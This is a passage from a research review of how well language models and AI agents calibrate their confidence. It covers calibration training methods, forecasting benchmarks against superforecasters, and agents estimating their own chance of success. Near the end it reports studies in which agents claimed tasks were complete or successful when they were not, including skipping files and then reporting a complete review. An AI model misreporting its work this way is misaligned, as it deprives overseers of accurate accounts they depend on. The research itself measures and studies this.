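| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary reasoning training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Math | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Math | Ordinary reasoning training | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
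| Math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

After ordinary reasoning training, the ECE was close to the error rate on both familiar and new tasks, which suggests the models gave almost every answer with near-total confidence. RLCR removed most of the ECE on familiar tasks with almost no loss of accuracy. On new tasks it roughly halved the ECE, but the ECE was still seven times as high as on familiar tasks for the model trained on HotpotQA, and two and a half times as high for the model trained on math.

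A separate classifier, trained to judge the ordinary model's answers, did nearly as well as RLCR on familiar questions, with ECEs of 0.07 to 0.10. On new tasks its ECEs were 0.24 to 0.33, and RLCR transferred better in most comparisons. Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the RLCR model can use the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge its solution.

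Most of the benefit comes from the reward, and the rest comes from the written analysis of uncertainty. The ordinary model's ECE on new tasks fell only from 0.46 to 0.39 when it also wrote such an analysis, while the RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.21 to 0.26 when it skipped the analysis.

Damani and colleagues also added up the confidences a model gave to different answers to the same question. The total should not exceed 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On new tasks they often exceeded 100%, though by less than the ordinary model's. The researchers acknowledge that the RLCR model may still be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

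### Why a calibration reward can stall

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three open reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 50%. If the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to that value is

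$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and *J* is the average reward over all the values the model might state. Suppose a model solves a certain question 30% of the time, but says 95% in 98% of its attempts and 30% in the rest. The honest value earns far more than the average, but the push towards it is only 0.008. If the model said 30% half of the time, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times as strong.

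Wang and colleagues observed this stall when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve, because the model's confidence mostly moved between a few high values. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of math problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and rewrite the confidence in each one, setting it halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that response. On a question the model solves 30% of the time, right answers get 65% and wrong ones get 15%, so the average confidence is still 30%. They then select equal numbers of responses at each confidence value. The model learns confidence from all of these responses, but learns reasoning only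 from the correct ones.

On eight sets of questions outside math, CalibSFT lowered the ECE of RLCR from 0.31 to 0.18 and raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71. It also improved four similar reinforcement learning methods. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT reduced the base model's ECE on those questions from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to state lower confidence on unfamiliar questions but had not become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

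*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* also found that stated confidence clusters on fewer than ten values after RLCR. Its method avoids this by measuring confidence as the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which training can adjust directly.

#### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its confidence twice, once before it starts to reason and once after it has answered. Training rewards the first number for matching the share of all attempts at the question that succeed, and the second for matching the outcome of the current attempt. Their version of GRPO also omits the division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had identified as a source of overconfidence.

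They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on math and then tested them on three other subjects. The larger model was well calibrated on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, with an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.130 for RLCR and 0.400 for ordinary reasoning training. But the math training did not prevent it from being overconfident on SimpleQA's short factual questions, where its ECE was 0.399. It answered 5% of those correctly, so its average confidence must have been about 45%.

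To check whether the matching of targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, so that the number given before reasoning had to predict the individual attempt. The swap made the smaller model slightly better calibrated on the familiar math problems, but it worsened both models' calibration by 0.03 to 0.23 on all three new subjects.

Low calibration error did not always mean useful confidence. Another method in the comparison reached an ECE of 0.023 on math with the larger model, but its AUROC was only 0.508, so it had learned little more than its own average accuracy. The smaller CALIBER model had nearly the same problem on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.093 and an AUROC of 0.585.

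#### How much error remains

*RL-ARC* also tests RLCR, along with a variation in which the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. After a right answer, the reward is lower if the two confidence levels differ. After a wrong answer, it falls as confidence in the reasoning rises. With Qwen3-8B, the variation had an ECE of 0.17 on new tasks, compared with 0.22 for RLCR.

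Some of that gain may come from a general push towards stating lower confidence, because the extra terms make the reward improper. If both terms have a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns the most by stating 48%. This bias lowers ECE on tasks where the model is overconfident and would raise it elsewhere. It cannot explain the small rise in AUROC, from 0.66 to 0.69.

The table lists results from the three later studies. Each trained its models on math and averaged ECE over several new tasks. The tasks differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

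| Later method | Model | Ordinary reasoning training: new | RLCR: familiar | RLCR: new | Later method: familiar | Later method: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ARC | Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| CALIBER | 7 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| CALIBER | 30 billion parameters | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

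The repair partly carries over to new tasks. Every method cut calibration error on them by at least 40% compared with ordinary reasoning training, but the newest methods all still have an error near 0.17 there, even where they have almost eliminated it on math. CALIBER's reported error on math is somewhat too low, because Finlay and colleagues used the same math questions to choose which checkpoint of each model to report.

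Calibration training sometimes preserves accuracy less well than it did for Damani and colleagues. In *RL-ARC*, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 59.5% on math after ordinary reasoning training but 52.1% after RLCR. In Finlay and colleagues' tests, the larger model answered 60% of GPQA questions correctly after ordinary training, 43% after RLCR, and 58% after CALIBER.

### What a model learns about itself

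These results don't show whether the training teaches a model to detect its own errors or to rely on a cue that usually accompanies correct answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, distinguished between these possibilities. They trained ten open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model made its prediction before answering, using an adapter and a small output layer that reads its internal activations.

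They compared the predictions with two quantities. *Accuracy* is the probability that the original model gives to the right option. *Consistency* measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option gets everything. A model that puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of three others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

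Training seemed to make the models' confidence a much better guide to their accuracy. Before training, their stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Part of this increase may come from reading confidence from the new output layer instead of the model's text.

Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84) on arithmetic, but more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81) on medicine. When the model consistently chose a wrong option in the medical test, it often predicted a high chance of success, and it never predicted less than 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

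Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test fell between kinds of problem the models had trained on, whereas the medical and scientific tests covered separate topics, such as ophthalmology or philosophy. Tests of models trained on arithmetic confirmed this, as their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the distance to the nearest training questions grew.

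The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this ability transferred to every dataset. They learned to track accuracy later, and that ability did not transfer. Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an outside observer who has seen the model fail on a topic and expects it to fail there again. On an unfamiliar topic, the model has no such record and can rely only on how strongly it prefers an answer.

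That preference is a good guide as long as the model's wrong answers vary from sample to sample. A model that has only partly learned a date will spread its probability over several years, and its low consistency correctly indicates uncertainty. But a model that has learned a falsehood from its training text may favor it as strongly as any fact. Yax and colleagues argue that such errors may be undetectable from the model's internal signals, because a firmly held false belief can produce the same signal as a true one. Such errors are not rare. Besides the DeepSeek model mentioned earlier, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found them in a second model, which repeated two of its eight wrong answers in every further sample.

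Confidence and consistency may not be the same thing in every model. In the same audit, the two models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement among samples did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790. Three extra samples measure consistency only coarsely, but the gap is large. The models that Yax and colleagues trained were also small and answered without reasoning. A model that reasons at length can come across evidence against its preferred answer, and Yoon and colleagues found that this kind of exploration improves calibration.

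A model can be calibrated on familiar tasks even if it gives some wrong answers consistently. If 10% of its most consistent answers are wrong, it can learn to assign 90% confidence to all of them, even though it cannot tell which ones are wrong. On a new subject where misconceptions are more common, 40% of its most consistent answers might be wrong. A model that bases its confidence on consistency would still assign them 90%, and correcting this would require labeled questions from that subject.

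## Are models calibrated about future events?

Forecasting avoids several problems that distort exam results. When a model gives the probability of a future event, the answer cannot be in its training data, as Epoch AI points out. Nobody can select questions that models are already known to get wrong, and the correct answer depends only on what happens.

Forecasts of future events can't be scored until the outcomes are known, so many researchers use backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened but that its training data doesn't cover. Any system that can search the web may then find the answer. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, asked a search service for news of a company's stock up to July 2024, and the service returned the price from July 2025. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. Murphy (2026),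 in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, put the share at 1.5% after filtering.

### The parity claim

The best-known claim about AI forecasting appeared in July 2026, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with a long record of forecasting better than crowds and experts. ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing contest, releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and conflict records. The other half are *market questions* from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The prompt for these usually includes the market's probability from ten days before forecasts are due.

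Different systems answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. It subtracts a difficulty γ from the Brier score *b* on each question, averages the results, and converts the average to an index:

$$\text{index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{\overline{b-\gamma} + C}\right).$$

For market questions, γ is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due, and *C* is the average difficulty of all market questions. For dataset questions, the institute estimates γ from all forecasters' scores.

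The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. On the 57 market questions from that round that have since resolved, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, a difference of −0.017. That difference hasn't changed, but the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, because *C* rose as new questions resolved. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable.

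The institute could not statistically distinguish the best systems from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. These p-values don't establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good, particularly since half of the human score is based on 57 questions. The institute warns that its comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and says the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

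Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that its superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, but in 2024 worked largely alone and updated little. The company also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions and favor systems that can process a lot of data. An earlier Good Judgment article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a forecaster's warning that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

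The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results appear to be out as of early December. A Metaculus contest has a current human baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The summer result supports rough parity without relying on forecasts from 2024.

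### Copying the market

A forecaster can do well on market questions by repeating the price in the prompt. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market while relying heavily on market-based trackers.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) measured how much information forecasters add beyond the market price. Of 527 ForecastBench entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close.

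Dominus presents this as a comparison with the price that forecasters saw, but the count uses ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment, which is based on the newer price from the day forecasts were due. On questions where both prices are known, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so the entries lost to a better forecast than the one in their prompts. The result against the older price is similar but milder, with 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scoring no better than a forecaster who copied it. By the same reasoning, Cassi's system and the superforecasters probably beat the older price by more than the test suggests.

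Dominus also tests the superforecasters and Cassi's system separately, without the correction, because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because of its score on largely the same questions, so the system's p-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence.

If events priced at 70% happen 70% of the time, a system that copies the price is calibrated without making any judgment of its own. ForecastBench's leaderboard cannot distinguish calibration that comes from copying prices from calibration that comes from a system's own judgment.

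### Calibration without search or prices

The parity claim is about Brier scores, which depend on both calibration and how predictable the events are. For example, a constant forecast of zero gets an almost perfect score on ForecastBench's questions about tenfold spikes in armed conflict.

Bröcker's decomposition separates these parts, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applies it to forecasts. The study gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without search results or prices. On events that resolved after mid-2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the overall frequency. The table shows the decomposition for Claude Opus, with the square root of the reliability term in the last column.

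| Events resolved | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.233 | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.207 | 0.15 |
| From mid-2025 | 0.215 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.193 | 0.11 |

On the later events, Opus was less able to tell what would happen from what wouldn't, but its calibration was no worse. Calibration appeared to improve, but the confidence intervals for reliability overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. An error of 11 points is still substantial because it canceled about a third of the model's gain from resolution.

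Li and colleagues call the later events "post-cutoff", although three of the four Claude models have training cutoffs after mid-2025. This affects only about 50 of 1,500 questions for the Opus models, but around 480 of 1,150 for Sonnet 4.6, which may therefore have been trained on many of the outcomes.

Newer Claude models did not forecast better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Larger size did help among the much weaker Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion-parameter version had a Brier score of 0.234, which is 0.018 worse than the constant forecast. By the decomposition, its reliability term therefore exceeded its resolution term by 0.018, so its RMS calibration error was at least about 13 percentage points. The 32-billion-parameter version roughly matched the constant forecast.

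Some frontier models have done worse. Li and colleagues cite KalshiBench, a 2025 study by Nel, which found frontier models systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Most would have been more accurate if they had always forecast the overall frequency of the events, so they lost more through miscalibration than they gained by distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. But Murphy cites Prophet Arena, a 2025 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, as finding "impressive calibration". Prophet Arena supplies its models with news, which may account for some of the difference.

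### Correcting hedged forecasts

The leading systems add other components to a model. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results, and combines the forecasts of several models. In the AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, ten agents research each question independently. A supervising agent then looks up the points they disagree on, and a statistical correction produces the final forecast.

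Alur and colleagues designed the correction for a bias they call hedging, in which a model gives forecasts too close to 50%. In one example, OpenAI's o3 had to say whether a swimming record would stand for another month. It calculated a chance above 99% for any given week, then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unknown risks. The correction, a form of Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds of a forecast *p* by a constant *a*:

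$$\hat p = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}, \qquad a = \sqrt3 \approx 1.73.$$

The correction turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%, and leaves 50% unchanged. On 498 ForecastBench questions, it lowered the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The superforecasters scored 0.1110, so the correction moved the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead, although either difference could be due to chance. For any single event, the correction helps only if the original forecast was on the right side of 50%.

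Mathematically, this is temperature scaling, but it stretches the log-odds, while the usual correction shrinks them. Alur and colleagues suspect that RLHF causes the hedging, but they don't test this, and most studies find that preference training makes models overconfident.

Averaging is another possible cause. Suppose two forecasters start from 50% and each finds independent evidence that justifies 70%. Together, their evidence justifies 84%, but the average of their forecasts is 70%. The ten agents share a model and many sources, so the effect on them would be weaker. Still, the results fit this explanation, because the best value of *a* for the superforecasters' median forecasts was 1.72, which means that people's combined forecasts also needed to be moved farther from 50%. The best value for the AIA Forecaster was higher, at 2.27, so some hedging by the model may also contribute.

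The correction transfers only partly from one set of questions to another. When Alur and colleagues fitted it on ForecastBench itself, leaving out each question in turn, the Brier score fell to 0.1071. When they fitted it on a different set of forecasting questions, the score fell about half as much, to 0.1104. They used the fixed value of √3 to avoid this problem.

### Training on outcomes

A developer can also train the model itself on resolved questions, with a proper scoring rule as the reward. This is difficult because a single outcome gives little information about a probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model forecasts 60%. Under the Brier score, training adjusts the forecast in proportion to the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. That difference is +0.4 if the event happens and −0.6 if it doesn't, which averages to only +0.1. If the target were the true probability,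 the difference would be +0.1 every time.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used math problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model trained on the answers themselves. In another, it trained only on random yes-or-no outcomes, with each answer used as the percentage chance of a yes. Training on the random outcomes worked fairly well in one run, but in another the results were closer to those from rewarding only the format of the answer.

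For real events, Levy therefore used Polymarket prices as training targets. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters made predictions closer to those prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But training towards market prices teaches a model to imitate the market, so the result shows good calibration only to the extent that the market is calibrated.

The training algorithm may also have contributed to the advantage of prices as training targets. Levy used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec found that this division pushes forecasts of random outcomes to the extremes. When the target is a fixed price, the reward doesn't depend on a random outcome, so this bias disappears.

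Other projects have trained successfully on outcomes. Murphy reports that Turtel and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way, and that its Brier score was 27% better than that of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had not been trained on outcomes. Better calibration, better resolution or both could explain that gain. The clearest evidence on calibration still comes from the runs in Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment that left out GRPO's division.

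### The model or the system around it

Murphy measured how much each part of a forecasting system contributes. A Gemini 3.1 Pro agent searches the web step by step, and after each step it writes down its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The system runs the agent five times, averages the log-odds, and applies a correction that can shift forecasts differently for each source of questions. The table shows how much each part added to the Brier Index, here defined as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on 400 backtest questions.

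| Part of the system | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Web search | 4.6 |
| Market price in the prompt | 3.7 |
| Written record of beliefs | 3.0 |
| Five runs instead of one | 1.2 |
| Final correction | 0.4 (not significant) |

The paper's abstract calls the gain from the correction significant, but its detailed results don't support that. On the same scale, the AIA Forecaster's correction gained about 1.0 point. Part of the difference may come from how the forecasts were averaged, since averaging log-odds keeps them further from 50% than averaging probabilities does.

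A small gain from correction suggests that the system was already well calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues proved that a predictor is calibrated exactly when no relabeling of its outputs lowers its expected loss. Murphy tried only simple relabelings, on a few hundred questions, but they barely helped. The correction also didn't help when the prompt left out market prices, so those prices don't explain the result.

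Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly well calibrated on average, even without search, market prices or tools. Applying a single correction to all questions left its score at 63.8. Applying a separate shift for each question source raised it to 64.6, a small but significant gain, so its errors partly depended on the kind of question. When the prompt also included market prices and the usual frequency of each kind of event, the separate shifts added 2.7 points. Most of that gain came from dataset questions, where the shifts offset the harm the added frequencies had done to the model's forecasts.

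A strong model can thus provide good average calibration, while the surrounding system provides most of the accuracy and removes some errors specific to certain kinds of question. Weaker models depend more on outside help. On market questions, Dominus found that ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median index of 51.5 without the market price, barely above the 50 for always forecasting 50%. With the price, their median was 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it.

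Direct measurements of calibration in complete systems are still rare. In a version of Murphy's system that used the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, the correction reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.055 to 0.043 over 791 forecasts. With that many forecasts in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 by chance, so the remaining error is close to the smallest the test could detect.

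## Do AI agents know their own chances of success?

An agent's success at a task is also a future event, but the agent's own actions determine it. A model rating its confidence in an exam answer is judging something that already exists, whereas an agent predicting its success on a long task has to foresee its own mistakes, including those it will never notice. Small errors in its estimated error rate compound over many steps. If a job takes 50 steps, and each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error that the agent never repairs, the agent succeeds 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. If it assumes a 1% chance per step, it expects to succeed 61% of the time.

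Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call this quantity P(IS), for "I succeed":

$$P(\text{IS}) = \Pr(\text{an agent built on model } M \text{ succeeds at task } t \mid \mathcal{I}),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available when someone asks. It extends P(IK), the measure Kadavath and colleagues used for single questions. Because $\mathcal{I}$ grows during the work, a calibrated agent's estimate for one task may rise or fall. Its average over many tasks should stay at the actual success rate from start to finish.

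### One hundred software tasks

Kaddour and colleagues randomly drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changing an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each task. A second agent, built on the same model but not doing the task itself, estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch. It could read the code but not run the tests.

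| Time of estimate | GPT: predicted | GPT: AUROC | Gemini: predicted | Gemini: AUROC | Claude: predicted | Claude: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
| A quarter through | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| Three quarters through | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
| After the work | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
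| After looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |
| *Actual success* | *35%* | | *22%* | | *27%* | |

All but one of the average estimates were above the actual success rate. The Brier scores of the estimates made before and after the work ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, so a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, would have beaten all of them.

Average confidence also changed far more than it would for a calibrated agent. Claude's fell from 64% to 17% during the work, then returned to 61% once there was a patch to review. Kaddour and colleagues call the fall "cold feet" and found it almost useless for predicting success, since average confidence was nearly the same on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Claude's confidence even fell more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

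This uninformative doubt still gave GPT and Claude their lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.19 each. When most attempts fail, lower confidence overall improves calibration, as it did for o3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The paper reports that bug-hunting gives the best calibration, but for these two models it was better only than the estimates made before and after the work.

Seeing the finished patch did not help the models tell success from failure. All three had a higher AUROC when predicting before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, although with 100 tasks none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance beforehand because it would have to guess the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%,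 but the patch failed.

### Why looking for bugs helped

In the last version of the review, the agent was prompted to look for flaws before giving a probability. One patch added a single line so that a library catalog would return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success because the line was consistent with its neighbors. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found that another function would still omit the identifier from the results, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Across all tasks, the instruction cut ECE by 0.12 to 0.13 in each model and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

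A bug-hunting prompt could work by lowering every estimate or by lowering the estimates for bad patches more. It lowered GPT's estimates almost equally, by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones, and AUROC did not improve. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01. With a sample this small, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.04 on new tasks, so 0.01 is too good to expect there. But the result shows that bug-hunting did not improve GPT's estimates in any way that rescaling could not.

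For the other two models, the search seems to have found real evidence. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant, because only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's worked.

Models' favoritism towards their own work does not explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. GPT's patches did work more often over the full set of tasks, so both models may have recognized the better ones.

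### Confidence during the work

Agents do not always lose confidence as they work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software problems, and asked them for their probability of success after every action. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve but also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC increased at first and then fell below its starting value.

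The two studies may have found opposite drifts because their set-ups differed. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer and prompted it to consider signs of confusion. Contrary to their expectations, Barkan and colleagues also found that reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting their own success. Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence in exam answers therefore may not extend to long tasks.

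Early estimates might fail even in a well-calibrated agent because it may not yet have chosen the approach that decides the outcome. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open models answered hard questions by searching the web and rated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, confidence separated eventual successes from failures with an AUROC of at most 0.60, compared with an average of 0.85 at the last step.

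On one set of questions, 87% of the attempts contained an explicit change of direction, with an average of 8.5 changes per attempt. Confidence before the last change was a poor predictor of the result. In one example, an agent looked for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when a new combination of search terms led to the right man.

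### What the agent can check

The last-step AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 for ordinary reviews of finished patches. One likely reason is that a web research agent can check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, whereas a coding agent here cannot see the tests that decide whether its patch passes.

Agents' final reports show the same contrast, although these reports are not probabilities. *AutoformBench* (2026) has agents write mathematics in Lean, a language in which software checks every proof. Of 2,969 final reports of "solved" or "unsolved", 2,959 agreed with the grader.

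In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents extend their own code over many steps, and each step must pass hidden tests. Steps that agents reported complete without mentioning a shortcoming failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Those figures imply that agents gave such a report on 73% of the steps that passed and about 52% of those that failed. As a yes-or-no predictor of success, the report has an AUROC of only about 0.6. One agent built a page-layout program that passed all the public tests but gave some elements the wrong size. The public tests covered such elements twice, while the hidden tests covered them 22 times.

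Models also differ in how well they judge the same evidence. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents control a robot and must decide from camera images and sensor readings whether they have finished. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success on 15% of its failed attempts and Claude Opus 5 on 34%. Across all claims of success, Astra was right 95% of the time and Opus 5 was right 73% of the time.

Agents sometimes give false reports for reasons other than poor judgment. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents asked to review a set of files often skipped some and then claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files.

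### Do stronger agents predict better?

Stronger agents have smaller gaps between predicted and actual success, but this is partly because they fail less often. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, on two sets of tasks done by typing commands, such as repairing code or configuring a server. Before acting, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The ratio columns, calculated from the study's figures, divide the gap by the failure rate to allow for differences in skill.

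| Model | TBLite: success | TBLite: gap (points) | TBLite: gap ÷ failure rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | Terminal-Bench 2.1: gap (points) | Terminal-Bench 2.1: gap ÷ failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 | 0.48 | 62% | 15 | 0.40 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 | 0.49 | 32% | 24 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 | 0.66 | 22% | 41 | 0.52 |

GLM-5.2 has the smallest gap between predicted and actual success on both sets. Relative to failure rate, though, its gap is no smaller than that of Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on this kind of task. On TBLite, that training raised actual success by 13 points and lowered predicted success by only about 3, so most of the improvement in calibration came from greater skill. A more skilled model can be better calibrated even when its prediction is the same. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an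 88% chance of success, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

Each model's predicted success was lower on the harder set, and the drop was roughly 80 to 90% as large as the drop in its actual success. The study includes only one frontier model, so it cannot show how calibration varies among the strongest systems.

Two leading models differed widely in overconfidence in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. Agents searched a folder of financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. With irrelevant documents mixed in, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was right 79% of the time at an average confidence of 98%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was right 81% of the time at an average confidence of 88%, counting only answers that came with a confidence number. With only the relevant documents, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 points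 for GPT-5.6-sol and 2 for Claude Fable 5. Both models' gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the grader rejected some correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. The two models were similarly accurate, so differences in skill explain little of the contrast.

Barkan and colleagues found a similar difference between AI developers when models predicted their own success on short programming tasks. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models but showed no trend among GPT and Llama models.

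### Open conjectures

Models can also badly overestimate their chances in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13 that were already solved, badly stated or unclear. Over about three weeks, the model settled 9 of the remaining 87, with proofs checked in Lean. Its average stated probability was 0.617, and its success rate was 0.103.

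| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (5%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5%) |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (18%) |
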